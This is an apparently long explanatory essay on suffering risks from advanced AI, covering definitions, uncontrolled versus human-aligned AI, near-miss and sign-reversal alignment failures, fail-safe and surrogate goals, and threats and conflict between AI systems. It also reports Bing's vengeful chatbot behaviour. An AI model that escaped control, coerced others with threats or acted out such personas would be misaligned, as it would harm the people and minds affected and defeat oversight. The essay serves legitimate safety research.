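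Other writers count s-risks as existential risks. LessWrong's entry on the subject lists them as an example under Bostrom's original definition, because they threaten to curtail humanity's potential. Whether that is true of the last row depends on what "potential" means. If no future with so much misery could fulfill humanity's potential, then every s-risk is an existential risk. A classical utilitarian, who thinks the 10^35 happy lives outweigh the misery, will disagree.

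### Measuring suffering against the past or the future

The original definition compares future suffering with what has happened on Earth so far, and it is easy to apply to present-day cases. For example, *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes factory farming because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

A fixed threshold works less well for very large futures. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 miserable lives. A civilisation of 10^35 people exceeds it unless fewer than one person in ten billion is miserable, a standard no society has come near. A smaller civilisation of 10^25 people, half of them in agony, stays below it. If nearly every future that includes space settlement counts as an s-risk, the term is no help in choosing between them.

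Measuring the share of lives that are miserable instead has a worse flaw. In a world where everyone suffers terrible torture, adding people whose torture is slightly milder would lower the average suffering, though it would only create more victims. The institute held that another being in agony is just as bad however many there already are, and anyone who agrees would care about the total rather than the share.

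Althaus and Gloor kept total suffering as the measure but changed what they compared it with. Since an edit in August 2019, their paper has defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. They count only suffering that people can influence, because the universe may contain far more that nobody can affect. A bibliography that lists the paper as Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, preserves an older summary, which warns of "astronomical quantities of suffering".

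The new wording ties the term to the worst outcomes, since an event must now stand out against everything else one expects to go wrong. The Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2019 had used similar language, describing its focus as "the worst risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)". That phrase may have been only a loose description, however, because it can also mean the worst of the s-risks.

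The change makes the term more useful for setting priorities but less clear. Althaus and Gloor kept their example of 10^25 unhappy beings, but it no longer clearly fits. If someone expects 10^30 miserable lives in the future anyway, 10^25 more would add only 0.001 per cent, which hardly seems significant. Two people with different forecasts can now disagree about whether the same event is an s-risk, and the more pessimistic one will count fewer events as s-risks.

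Both definitions remain in use. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes the newer one but describes the victims' suffering as intense and involuntary. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, adopts a version of the older one from Baumann that requires "severe suffering". Without the word "severe", an enormous number of minor pains might qualify. Knutsson also says that writers generally count a future as an s-risk even if it contains many fortunate lives alongside vast severe suffering.

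### Daniel's talk in Boston

The idea reached a wider audience in 2017, when Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute spoke at the effective altruism conference EA Global in Boston. *S-risks* (Daniel 2017), the written version of the talk, begins with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A copy of a woman's mind, called Greta, runs on a small device and refuses to work as a virtual servant. A man called Matt speeds up her time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel pointed out that Matt has no wish to make Greta suffer and only wants her to obey. One victim is not an s-risk, but Daniel asked his listeners to imagine her confinement repeated across a huge population of such minds.

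Daniel then placed s-risks on a chart of Bostrom's that sorts risks by scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Extinction affects all future generations and takes away everything they would have valued. Daniel defined s-risks as worse than extinction in both scope and severity, because they could affect sentient beings throughout the universe and give them lives worse than no life at all. He therefore called them "the worst existential risks".

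His presentation treated s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, which conflicts with the 10^25 example. In June 2019 he qualified this, writing that if a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, some people might consider humanity's potential fulfilled, and such a future would then be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

In the talk transcribed in Daniel's *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, an audience member asked why a superintelligence would run minds that suffer when it could run them without feelings. Daniel answered that programmers already train many AI systems with signals of how well or badly they are doing, and that this method may still be used when the systems can feel. He did not claim that today's programs suffer to any large extent.

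Another question was whether beings with bad lives might still prefer to exist. Daniel replied that most people would choose an hour of dreamless sleep over an hour of torture, so some experiences must be worse than none. This is a good answer to the claim that existence is always better, but it doesn't settle what to do about a being that suffers and still wants to live. Daniel thought there would often be practical reasons to respect its wishes.

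According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, LessWrong received the talk positively. The comments on the site's copy of the text, *S-risks*, were more mixed. One reader complained of having to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was, and thought it useless to generalise from fiction. Daniel then put a definition at the top. Another admitted to having assumed that s-risks could be ignored because they were less likely than extinction, and now saw that this did not follow. A third had thought the idea was "conventional wisdom" on LessWrong and was surprised that anyone found it new. Outsiders also told the foundation that its research was often too long and broad, and that readers might dismiss it as absurd.

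### How an s-risk could come about

Daniel thought that suffering on such a scale could happen by accident or through conflict, though he accepted the common objection that hardly anyone would set out to cause it. For example, the first machines able to suffer might have no way to tell us, and people might build huge numbers of them without realizing that they suffer.

Tobias Baumann, who also wrote for the institute, classified s-risks more fully in a typology published in 2018 and updated in 2022. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal also causes great suffering. Whoever causes it either does not care or would like to avoid it but will not give up the efficiency. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, because miserable conditions are the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. Besides economic pressure, Baumann lists the search for knowledge, as when an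 AI simulates minds to predict what they will do, and entertainment. People have enjoyed gladiator fights and public executions, and violent games would cause harm if their characters could feel.

In agential s-risks, someone intends the harm. Baumann mentions sadism, hatred of an out-group and the wish to punish as motives, all of which war tends to strengthen. The danger also grows, Baumann adds, when cruel or psychopathic people hold power. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, involve no powerful agent. Baumann considers these the least worrying, because we have seen no sign of alien life and have little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale.

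This classifies most of the suffering Tomasik forecasts as incidental. If settlers spread wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would be incidental rather than natural because people would have caused it. Suffering in simulations and subroutines is incidental too. Baumann separately distinguishes s-risks we can already imagine from those we cannot, such as Tomasik's "black swans", and suspects that the unknown ones may make up most of the total. His main addition to Tomasik's list is deliberate cruelty.

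Threats are hard to classify. If Matt hurts Greta only to make her obey, her suffering is neither a by-product nor something he wants for its own sake. Baumann discusses threats under agential s-risks. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation listed malevolence, accident and conflict as three separate causes, and considered conflict among the most important. This division seems more useful for finding remedies, because keeping sadists out of power would not stop two ruthless rivals who aren't sadists from threatening each other.

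### Whether s-risks deserve priority

In Boston, Daniel warned that the fact that s-risks are the worst risks does not by itself make preventing them the best thing to do. They are the worst in scope and severity because he defined them that way. Deciding whether to work on them also requires knowing how likely they are, how many people already work on them, and whether anything can be done. One LessWrong commenter suspected him of arguing that preventing s-risks is best simply because they are the worst risks, though he had called that argument flawed.

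Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. His argument assumed only two technologies, superintelligent AI and machines that can feel, and people expected both for reasons unrelated to s-risks. He rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to obey religious commands, because he thought the evidence made s-risks a real possibility. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, likewise called s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

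Althaus and Gloor based their case on the number of ways an s-risk could come about. If ten independent scenarios each had a 2% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate such combined chances. But the scenarios are not independent, because most of them require computers that can suffer. If computers cannot suffer, none of those scenarios can happen. Daniel's comparison has a similar weakness, because an AI that kills everyone causes extinction whatever it does next, but it causes an s-risk only if it goes on to create suffering on a vast scale. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Althaus and Gloor also suggested that people avoid the subject because it is horrible and because they want to believe in a good future. They are probably right, but this bias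 is not evidence of how likely s-risks are.

The claim that few people work on s-risks is easier to check. In 2016 Althaus and Gloor knew of no other organisation focused mainly on s-risks, though they acknowledged valuable work by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. A later LessWrong post, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, still asked why so few people in effective altruism and AI safety gave s-risks priority. But work done for other reasons may also help. DiGiovanni notes, for example, that reducing political polarisation might lower s-risks, and many people work on that.

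Much existing work on AI risk is about avoiding extinction, but Daniel gave an example of a measure that would mainly reduce s-risks. If engineers could make every superintelligent AI shut itself down after 1,000 years, this would do little to prevent extinction, since an AI could kill everyone long before then, but it would prevent suffering from continuing past that point. He meant this as a toy example, but it shows that some useful measures would occur only to people thinking about s-risks.

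Whether anyone can reduce s-risks is the least certain part of the case. Althaus and Gloor compared creating a future with vast happiness and little suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and argued that steering away from the worst outcomes could be easier. This sounds plausible, but it requires knowing which outcomes to avoid and which actions lead to them. Baumann himself notes that the field has no clear feedback to learn from. Daniel claimed only that the problem was "at least minimally tractable", and said his institute had found no "silver bullet".

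Philosophers use the term cluelessness for the problem that an action's distant effects may depend on so much we cannot foresee that we have no idea whether it does good or harm. DiGiovanni replies that some states of the world last for a very long time, and that an AI that gained control and protected its own goals from change might create one. Someone trying to prevent that needs to predict only the next few decades, rather than the next billion years. One can also help later generations, who will know more, for example by promoting norms against risking immense suffering. This makes the problem more manageable, though DiGiovanni admits that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting states are dangerous.

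### What depends on suffering-focused ethics

People can accept these claims about probability, neglect and tractability without holding a special view of suffering. They can also agree that s-risks are bad, since almost everyone would rather avoid severe suffering if nothing else were at stake. Ethical views become decisive when s-risk work competes with efforts to prevent extinction, because a long future could also contain astronomical amounts of happiness.

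Althaus and Gloor compared the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in the future with a person's "exchange rate", the amount of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. By that person's values, preventing extinction does good only if the ratio is higher than the exchange rate. If the ratio is 100, a classical utilitarian, whose rate is 1, should want humanity to survive, but someone whose rate is 1,000 should not expect survival to do good overall.

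Some leading effective altruists had privately put the ratio at a million to one, which would satisfy even the second person. Althaus and Gloor thought nobody could know the future well enough to justify that figure. But they accepted that the ratio was above one, and plausibly well above, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. A classical utilitarian who accepts their forecast therefore has reason to prevent extinction, and needs some further reason to work on s-risks first.

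The Effective Altruism Foundation gave donors two possible reasons to prioritize s-risks. They might think s-risks are especially neglected relative to how much can be done about them, or they might be unusually pessimistic about the future. The foundation considered the first reason stronger, though it would weaken as more people took up the work.

Some views weaker than negative utilitarianism are also enough. DiGiovanni's example, which is close to Narveson's principle, is that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

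People unsure which moral view is right might also favour s-risk work, because severe suffering is bad on most moral views, while what counts as good differs between them. MacAskill has used the option-value argument to conclude instead that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, so that humanity can go on reflecting. DiGiovanni answers, much as Tomasik did, that s-risks tend to occur in futures no longer guided by human values. Space settlers might also spread out before they had agreed on anything, and the distances between the stars would then make it hard for them to act together. If so, humanity could lose the chance to reflect without going extinct, though this alone does not show whether that is more likely than extinction or easier to prevent.

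## Whether safer AI means less suffering

People who wanted to prevent s-risks and expected AI to shape the long future could have joined the researchers at MIRI and in Oxford who were already trying to make advanced AI safe. They hesitated because they judged the possible outcomes differently. In MIRI's view, an AI that escaped human control would leave a future worth nothing and an AI with good goals would make an astronomically good one, so any increase in the chance of success was a gain. Someone who counts only suffering cannot assume that either future would be free of it. An AI indifferent to people might still run simulations full of pain, and an AI that did what people wanted might fill space with new minds, some of which would suffer, so it isn't obvious which future would be worse.

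The suffering-focused writers did agree with MIRI that altruists should focus on AI. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Gloor reasoned that a smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, so anyone who cares about the quality of the future has reason to influence those goals early and to install safety precautions.

### Controlled and uncontrolled AI

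Tomasik stopped donating to MIRI in 2010, partly because of his doubts about "friendly" AI. He returned to the question in May 2014 with *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, which he kept adding to until at least 2016. He had found no detailed analysis of how people concerned mainly with suffering should think about advanced AI.

He made up scores, in arbitrary units, to compare a typical rogue AI with one inspired by human values. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented.

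| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | none given |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | −100 |
| Wildlife, real and simulated | none given | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | none given | −15 |
| Making the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
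| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

In Tomasik's comparison, a rogue AI causes more suffering through experiments than a human-inspired AI because it lacks empathy, whereas people already try to reduce the pain of laboratory animals. It causes less through subroutines because paperclips need no computation once they are made. Human values need continual computation, for example to keep simulated people happy. The largest source of suffering he listed only for human-inspired AI was simulations such as video games with conscious monsters, or a simulated party where spiders eat insects on the ceiling. He didn't think most such simulations would contain intense suffering, but there might be enormous numbers of them.

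Tomasik did not add up the columns. The sums differ by less than a tenth and slightly favour the rogue AI, although he also writes that a first guess may favour the human-inspired one. Small changes to the scores would reverse the order, and a different assumption about the AI's goals could change the totals much more. If the rogue AI wanted to minimise something, such as the number of cancer cells, it might prefer a smaller universe. Tomasik would then change its score for physics from −100 to perhaps +50, which would bring its total to −60. He said that the analysis had "huge error bars", so it can't support a preference for either kind of AI. It does show that the preference isn't obvious, and that was enough to separate him from MIRI.

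His priorities followed from this. He scored projects out of ten by their value to people who want to reduce suffering. Finding out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering got ten, and work on controlling AI and giving it the right values got four. He thought controlled AI "more likely good than bad" on present evidence but accepted that he might be wrong, and he expected AI control to attract large investment anyway because everyone has a reason to care about it. He suggested that suffering reducers spend the first five to ten years deciding whether they wanted human-controlled AI.

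That pace fit his expectations, which put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75%, assuming no major disaster. Others came to expect it much sooner. In a 2022 survey of leading machine learning researchers, which DiGiovanni cites, the median forecast was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059.

Tomasik preferred MIRI's work to general efforts to prevent accidents with automated systems, because MIRI studied the kind of AI that would settle space, while a swarm of runaway drones would kill people but not spread beyond Earth. He would have put more money into rough safety methods, though. He thought MIRI was aiming for the best outcomes, whereas he wanted approaches that were reasonably likely to avoid terrible ones. He also disagreed with Bostrom, who thought AI built on clean mathematical principles was safer than AI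 modelled on the brain. Tomasik thought the mathematical kind had a better best case and a worse worst case, and he cared more about the worst case.

He saw more common ground on brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. Researchers already know roughly what such minds would want. They would seek some things and avoid others, and they would usually want to settle space, so there is little hope that a runaway system would be a harmless minimiser. A careless race to build emulations would then probably cause more suffering than a careful transition, and people with almost any values could work together to prevent such a race. He still gave this work only two points out of ten, partly because he thought engineers were slightly more likely to build AI from scratch first.

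### The near miss

Tomasik also argues in his essay that partial success could be worse than failure. If designers want an AI to create vast numbers of simulated human lives, and it leaves out detail to save computing power, the simulated people might go mad or suffer from mental disorders. A paperclip maximiser would almost never produce this outcome, because paperclips have nothing to do with people. A fully controlled AI would be unlikely to produce it for long, because people would notice and correct the mistake. Tomasik therefore thought the danger might be greatest when an AI has goals close to human values but people can no longer change those goals.

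In a near miss, the AI's designers get its goals almost right, and it causes more suffering than an AI with unrelated goals would have. Sotala and Gloor discuss a similar failure that Bostrom called "flawed realization". For instance, an AI that learned its values from human history might give weight to values that excuse suffering. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the "improper" dreams it might cause mattered more than the pain.

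A near miss can also come from a sign error. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI pursuing one of them has no reason to seek it out. An AI trained to reduce suffering must be able to recognise it, and a single reversal would make it use that ability to increase suffering. DiGiovanni reports a harmless case from OpenAI in 2019. Researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. The case shows that such reversals happen in practice, but not how often they would go unnoticed in a high-stakes system, where engineers would have far more reason to check.

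DiGiovanni also points out that teaching an AI to care about more kinds of beings, which many suffering-focused people want, would increase the number of possible victims if the training went wrong in this way.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how alignment work could backfire. Suppose the future contains 10 units of suffering if alignment fails, 100 in a near miss and 1 if it succeeds. Each of the last three columns gives the probabilities of these outcomes in a different situation.

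| Outcome | Suffering | Before the work | After it, with more near misses | After it, with no more near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Near miss | 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Alignment succeeds | 1 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Expected suffering | | 9.28 | 10.45 | 7.48 |

Before the work, expected suffering is 0.70 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 + 0.28 × 1 = 9.28. In the next column, alignment succeeds much more often and fails much less often, but expected suffering rises to 10.45 because the chance of a near miss rises from 2% to 5%. If that chance stays at 2%, the same reduction in failures lowers expected suffering to 7.48.

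Turning a failure into a success prevents 9 units of suffering, and turning a failure into a near miss adds 90, so the work does harm if more than one in eleven of the failures it prevents become near misses. If a near miss contained only 20 units, the threshold would be nearly half. The argument therefore depends on how much worse a near miss is than an ordinary failure, and nobody has a way to measure that.

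The figure for success is just as uncertain. If a successful AI spread sentient life so widely that it produced 15 units of suffering, alignment work would raise expected suffering from 13.2 to 14.2, even with no additional near misses. Tomasik's made-up scores, which are about equal for the two kinds of AI, are closer to this case than to the table. The table also leaves out happiness. A classical utilitarian would add the value of the good lives in a successful future, and might favor the alignment work even at 10.45.

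The near-miss argument is weaker as advice than it first appears. If partly successful alignment is the most dangerous outcome, then whether to work on alignment depends on how far the research will get without any one person's help. Someone who expects it to stall halfway has reason to stay out. If many researchers will carry it most of the way regardless, an additional researcher is more likely to turn a near miss into a success, and suffering reducers should want the work done thoroughly.

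### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Sotala had worked for MIRI before he joined the Foundational Research Institute, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. His 2017 paper with Gloor was more favourable to alignment than Tomasik's made-up scores. Sotala and Gloor argued that a superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering but could also prevent it.

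Sotala and Gloor's case for AI as a cure for suffering starts with competition. Bostrom had imagined a world in which most minds are copies of human brains that do nothing but work. If anxious copies were more productive than happy ones, employers who used happy copies would go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expected such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor objected that this assumes productivity and well-being happen to go together. A superintelligence with no rivals, called a singleton, could stop this competition. It could also stop cruelty. A player in today's computer games may kill thousands of characters, so if game characters could feel, the victims might outnumber everyone else in the civilisation.

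Ben West argued in 2017 that people are "not evil, just lazy": they tolerate cruelty when it is the cheapest way to get what they want, and give it up when they find a cheaper way. Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells may reduce the demand for factory farming. West admitted that the more efficient option could also be the crueler one.

The second half of the argument, reprinted from Gloor's 2016 paper *Suffering-focused AI safety*, treats AI as a cause of suffering. It covers suffering subroutines, flawed realization and what Bostrom calls "mind crime", in which an AI mistreats conscious minds inside its own simulations. It also gives a psychological reason why subroutines might experience more suffering than pleasure. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive ones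 encourage play and exploration that build up a person's skills and resources. An AI that ran a workforce by command might want its workers to flee danger but have little use for workers who build up resources of their own. This assumes that the AI would build minds with emotions like ours, and there is no evidence that it would.

More troubling are the ways in which an AI could cause suffering while doing what its makers asked. Sotala and Gloor describe several:

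- An AI that cares only about humans, or minds sufficiently like theirs, could ignore the suffering of all others.
- A classical utilitarian AI might be in too much of a hurry. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives, so the AI might build its settler robots with suffering subroutines if painless ones took longer to develop.
- An AI told to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, would almost certainly hand some of them to sadists.

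Engineers could count each of these as successful alignment. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* makes a related argument about present-day policy, warning that AI aligned with current social values could lock in society's moral failings.

Even so, Sotala and Gloor put general alignment work first among their recommendations. They reasoned that most people do not want vast suffering, so an AI that shared human values would probably try to prevent it. This is plausible where the suffering is visible and easy to avoid, but it is less reassuring about suffering subroutines, which most people have never heard of.

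Sotala and Gloor also criticised Bostrom's treatment of "maximin", the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom had rejected the rule because the worst outcome was extinction whatever anyone did, which would mean people might as well party. Sotala and Gloor replied that some outcomes are worse than extinction, and that under maximin we should avoid those. This answers Bostrom's example, but the rule still fails because it ignores probabilities. It treats a 5% chance of a near miss the same as a 0.02% chance, and no known measure rules out near misses altogether.

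### Fail-safe measures

Gloor's 2016 paper proposed focusing on fail-safe measures, which make the outcome less bad if control of an AI fails. In the invented example, such a measure might cut the suffering in a near miss from 100 units to 30. The alignment work, which increased expected suffering without the measure, would then reduce it from 7.88 units to 6.95, even with the additional near misses.

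Tomasik had already suggested some designs that would fail safely in this sense. An AI that minimises something is less likely to try to create new universes than one that maximises something. Simple goals, such as making identical paperclips, might need fewer suffering subroutines than complicated ones. Goals that use up resources might also be safer than goals that need few. An AI whose goal was to make only one paperclip on each planet would have enormous resources left over, and might use them to run simulations to make sure that it had succeeded. Tomasik also saw problems with these suggestions. The paperclip maximiser might try to create new universes, while the AI that needed fewer resources would be easier to bargain with. And a team able to stop an AI from settling space could probably have controlled it in the first place.

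Sotala and Gloor thought it would be much easier to give an AI goals that merely avoid terrible futures than to give it all of human morality. One of their proposals is a fallback goal. An AI would pursue its main goal only if it met certain safety criteria, and would otherwise switch to something simpler and less ambitious, such as buying time for people to solve the alignment problem. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the switch would have to work at the right moment.

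Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, also took sign errors seriously, and in 2017 he proposed never giving an AI a full description of human values. If an AI tried to maximise such a description, *V*, a small accident could make it maximise −*V* instead, and it would then know exactly which worlds people would find most horrible. By contrast, an AI whose only goal was to keep a power grid running would cause blackouts if its goal were reversed, but nothing in that goal would direct it towards torture.

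Such a separation protects only against reversed goals. An AI with a narrow goal might still run painful simulations because they were useful. Fallback goals might also fail if the mistake that ruined the main goal disabled the switch to the fallback. But fail-safe measures can be worth having even if they sometimes fail, and unlike the case for general alignment work, the case for them does not depend on knowing whether controlled AI would be better than uncontrolled AI.

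The choice of fallback goal also matters. Sotala and Gloor warned against using suffering reduction as the fallback where several powerful AIs exist, because others could create suffering, or threaten to, to force the AI with that goal to give in. An enemy can gain more from such threats when the AI cares more about suffering.

### Why AI systems might fight

By 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk mainly researched conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni argues that such conflict could cause suffering on a huge scale even if no AI involved had suffering as a goal. One side may have to carry out a threat it made to win a concession, which may leave everyone, including that side, worse off than if they had reached an agreement.

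DiGiovanni argues that even very intelligent systems can end up in such conflicts, drawing on research into why rational states go to war, above all by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two AIs dispute a resource worth 100 units, and each would lose 20 units by fighting. If they are equally strong, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units from a fight, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. Now suppose each has secret capabilities and therefore believes it has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects 60 units from fighting. No division of 100 gives both of them 60, so they fight, although an equal division would have left both better off on average.

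Intelligence helps only if the two sides can also share information that each has a reason to exaggerate or hide. Some of the research DiGiovanni describes is about how AIs could reveal such information and so remove the reason to take the risk.

Different ideas of fairness can cause the same failure even if the AIs keep no secrets from each other. If one AI thinks the 100 units should be divided equally and the other thinks it should get 75 because it discovered them, their demands add up to 125. Two companies that train their AIs separately could easily give them incompatible standards of fairness, which is one reason DiGiovanni wants laboratories to coordinate before they deploy such systems.

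Credible commitment makes matters both better and worse. Carrying out a threat after the victim has refused usually takes effort and gains nothing, so the victim may doubt that it will happen. An AI might remove that doubt by showing code that would carry out the threat automatically. But if the victim has meanwhile committed never to give in, the code carries out the threat and both sides lose.

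The same openness can support cooperation. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Each program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. Neither player gains by changing its program, because the change would end the other's cooperation. AI systems may be able to make more believable promises and threats than people can.

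### Surrogate goals

Baumann's 2018 article *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes making failed threats harmless by giving an AI an additional goal that nobody else cares about, so that anyone who threatens the AI will threaten that goal instead.

Suppose an AI called B looks after a population of digital people. A rival, A, demands 40 units of resources and threatens to torture those people if B refuses. B's designers could have prepared for this by training B to dislike something meaningless as much as it dislikes the torture, such as a rival filling a hard drive with the digit 7. A could then put the same pressure on B by threatening to write 7s, which takes fewer resources than running simulated people. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, a hard drive fills with 7s and no one is tortured.

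The surrogate goal reduces the harm when bargaining breaks down, but it does not make threats rarer, and B may still hand over the 40 units. If A carries out one threat in ten, those cases now result in rows of 7s instead of torture. A loses nothing, and both B and the digital people gain. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later studied a broader class of such arrangements, which they called "safe Pareto improvements". These are ways of delegating decisions, for example to an AI, that leave every party better off than it would otherwise be.

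The idea works only under demanding conditions. A must know about the surrogate goal and believe in it. B must respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If B gives in more readily to threats against the digital people, A will go back to threatening them, and if B gives in more readily to threats about the 7s, it becomes easier to exploit than before. B must also ignore the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it, or it will waste resources hunting for hard drives instead of protecting people. Finally, training has to produce all this reliably in a system clever enough to understand that the 7s don't matter, which resembles the alignment problem on a smaller scale.

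### From Clifton's agenda to language models

After Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict appeared in 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to build a research field around bargaining between systems that learn. The work would use game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting. The center also planned work on governance and on malevolence, including how a powerful AI might develop a desire to create suffering.

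The center published twelve research reports in 2021. One was a paper on what came to be called cooperative AI, and two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it. The center also advised a funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which helped the field grow. That year the center formed clearer views on how its own work might backfire, a worry Tomasik had raised about MIRI's work. In 2022 its programmes covered conflict between AIs, s-risk strategy, and Oesterheld's proposal about cooperating with agents in other universes.

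The center's summer 2025 update shows that it had begun to study existing AI systems. Its empirical research examined how undesirable personas emerge in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A persona is a character that a model adopts and keeps up, such as a hostile or vindictive one. The conceptual research went under the heading "strategic readiness". Mia Taylor, interim research director for the previous six months, was to leave at the end of August for the research organisation Forethought.

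The interest in personas fits DiGiovanni's account of how an AI could come to want to harm others. Training might reward spite, much as evolution did in people, because spite sometimes helps in competition. Or a model might copy vengeful behaviour from the human writing it learns from. DiGiovanni's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, which showed vengeful tendencies in conversations with users. Like OpenAI's training bug, this was an accident in public view and not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is or whether it would persist in a system with real power. However, researchers can measure personas now, which they cannot do with a war between superintelligences.

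### Too speculative, or already covered?

Critics can say that this work rests on too many guesses. DiGiovanni acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for s-risks, and that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards something other than suffering. The reply is that the mechanisms have precedents. Slavery and factory farming caused enormous suffering that their organisers mostly did not seek, and with more powerful technology the same indifference could cause suffering on a larger scale.

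These precedents support worries about suffering as a by-product much better than they support the scenarios about threats. For surrogate goals to prevent any suffering, several powerful AIs must exist, one of them must care about suffering, another must be willing to threaten it, some threats must be carried out, and the designers must have installed the surrogate in time. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five would be about 3%. That is not negligible when the stakes are astronomical, but each estimate is a guess, and nobody has observed anything that would correct it.

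Tomasik raised a related doubt in November 2015. He was coming to think that AI would develop slowly and look more like the Internet than like a single agent with a fixed goal. If so, he wrote, work on advanced AI might matter somewhat less than he had thought, and MIRI's models of advanced AI might be inaccurate. The same doubt would apply to fallback goals and surrogate goals, which assume an agent that consistently pursues definite goals.

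One can also accept the scenarios but object that ordinary alignment research already deals with them. This objection is strongest for the near miss, because everyone who trains an AI wants to avoid reversed goals, whether or not they have heard of s-risks. Yudkowsky's proposal also came from within mainstream alignment research. DiGiovanni accepts a version of this point, saying that the smaller problems suffering-focused researchers choose must be difficult or obscure enough that others might not solve them anyway.

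Aligned AIs could still come into conflict, because each would do what its owner wants and two owners can want incompatible things. Alignment would help in some cases, since DiGiovanni thinks an unaligned AI might be especially willing to start a conflict, but it would also let a cruel ruler use AI reliably. For these reasons, and because of near misses, DiGiovanni considers alignment work unlikely to be a robust way to reduce s-risks and thinks research on cooperation is arguably more robust.

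Companies might still solve part of the bargaining problem, because customers will not want AI agents that ruin negotiations. DiGiovanni doubts this will be enough when developers are racing each other. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe does not improve a system's average performance, so a company in a hurry has little reason to build it.

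## Compromise with people who hold other values

The researchers who worried about how AI systems would bargain also had to decide how to deal with people who held other values. Most effective altruists who cared about the far future wanted humanity to survive and spread through space, while Tomasik put the chance that settlement would increase suffering at about 70%. He still advised against trying to stop it, and the Foundational Research Institute published the same advice.

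### The case against resistance

Tomasik thought resistance would almost certainly fail, because only extreme measures could stop everyone from developing the technology. The people who carried on would come to hold most of the world's power, and they would strongly want AI and space settlement, because anyone who didn't would have dropped out. He saw more hope in a deal in which suffering reducers accepted settlement and the settlers, in return, took more care over the suffering it might cause, for instance by not spreading wildlife to other planets.

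Suppose, for illustration, that suffering reducers score 100 if they get everything they want and 0 if everyone ignores them. A fight with a 1% chance of total victory then has an expected score of 1, while a bargain with a 50% chance of securing safeguards that score 20 has an expected score of 10.

The settlers score 100 if they settle space on their own terms and 0 if they have to stay on Earth. Suppose a fight would lower their score by 5 points, through expense and delay, and the safeguards would lower it by 4.

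| | Suffering reducers | Settlers |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 1% × 100 = 1 | 99% × 100 − 5 = 94 |
| Bargain | 50% × 20 = 10 | 100 − 50% × 4 = 98 |

Both sides prefer the bargain. But if the fight itself used up none of the settlers' resources, they could expect 99 points from fighting and would reject the offer unless the safeguards reduced their payoff by less than 2 points. A weak party can get only concessions that take little from the stronger one. Tomasik had some reason to expect that safeguards would meet this condition, since a painless algorithm might need only slightly more resources to run than a painful one.

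The Effective Altruism Foundation made a similar bargain in Zurich when it withdrew a ballot initiative that had almost no chance of passing in exchange for a smaller increase in aid, which voters then approved. But the foundation could force a public vote, and suffering reducers have no such power over people who want to settle space.

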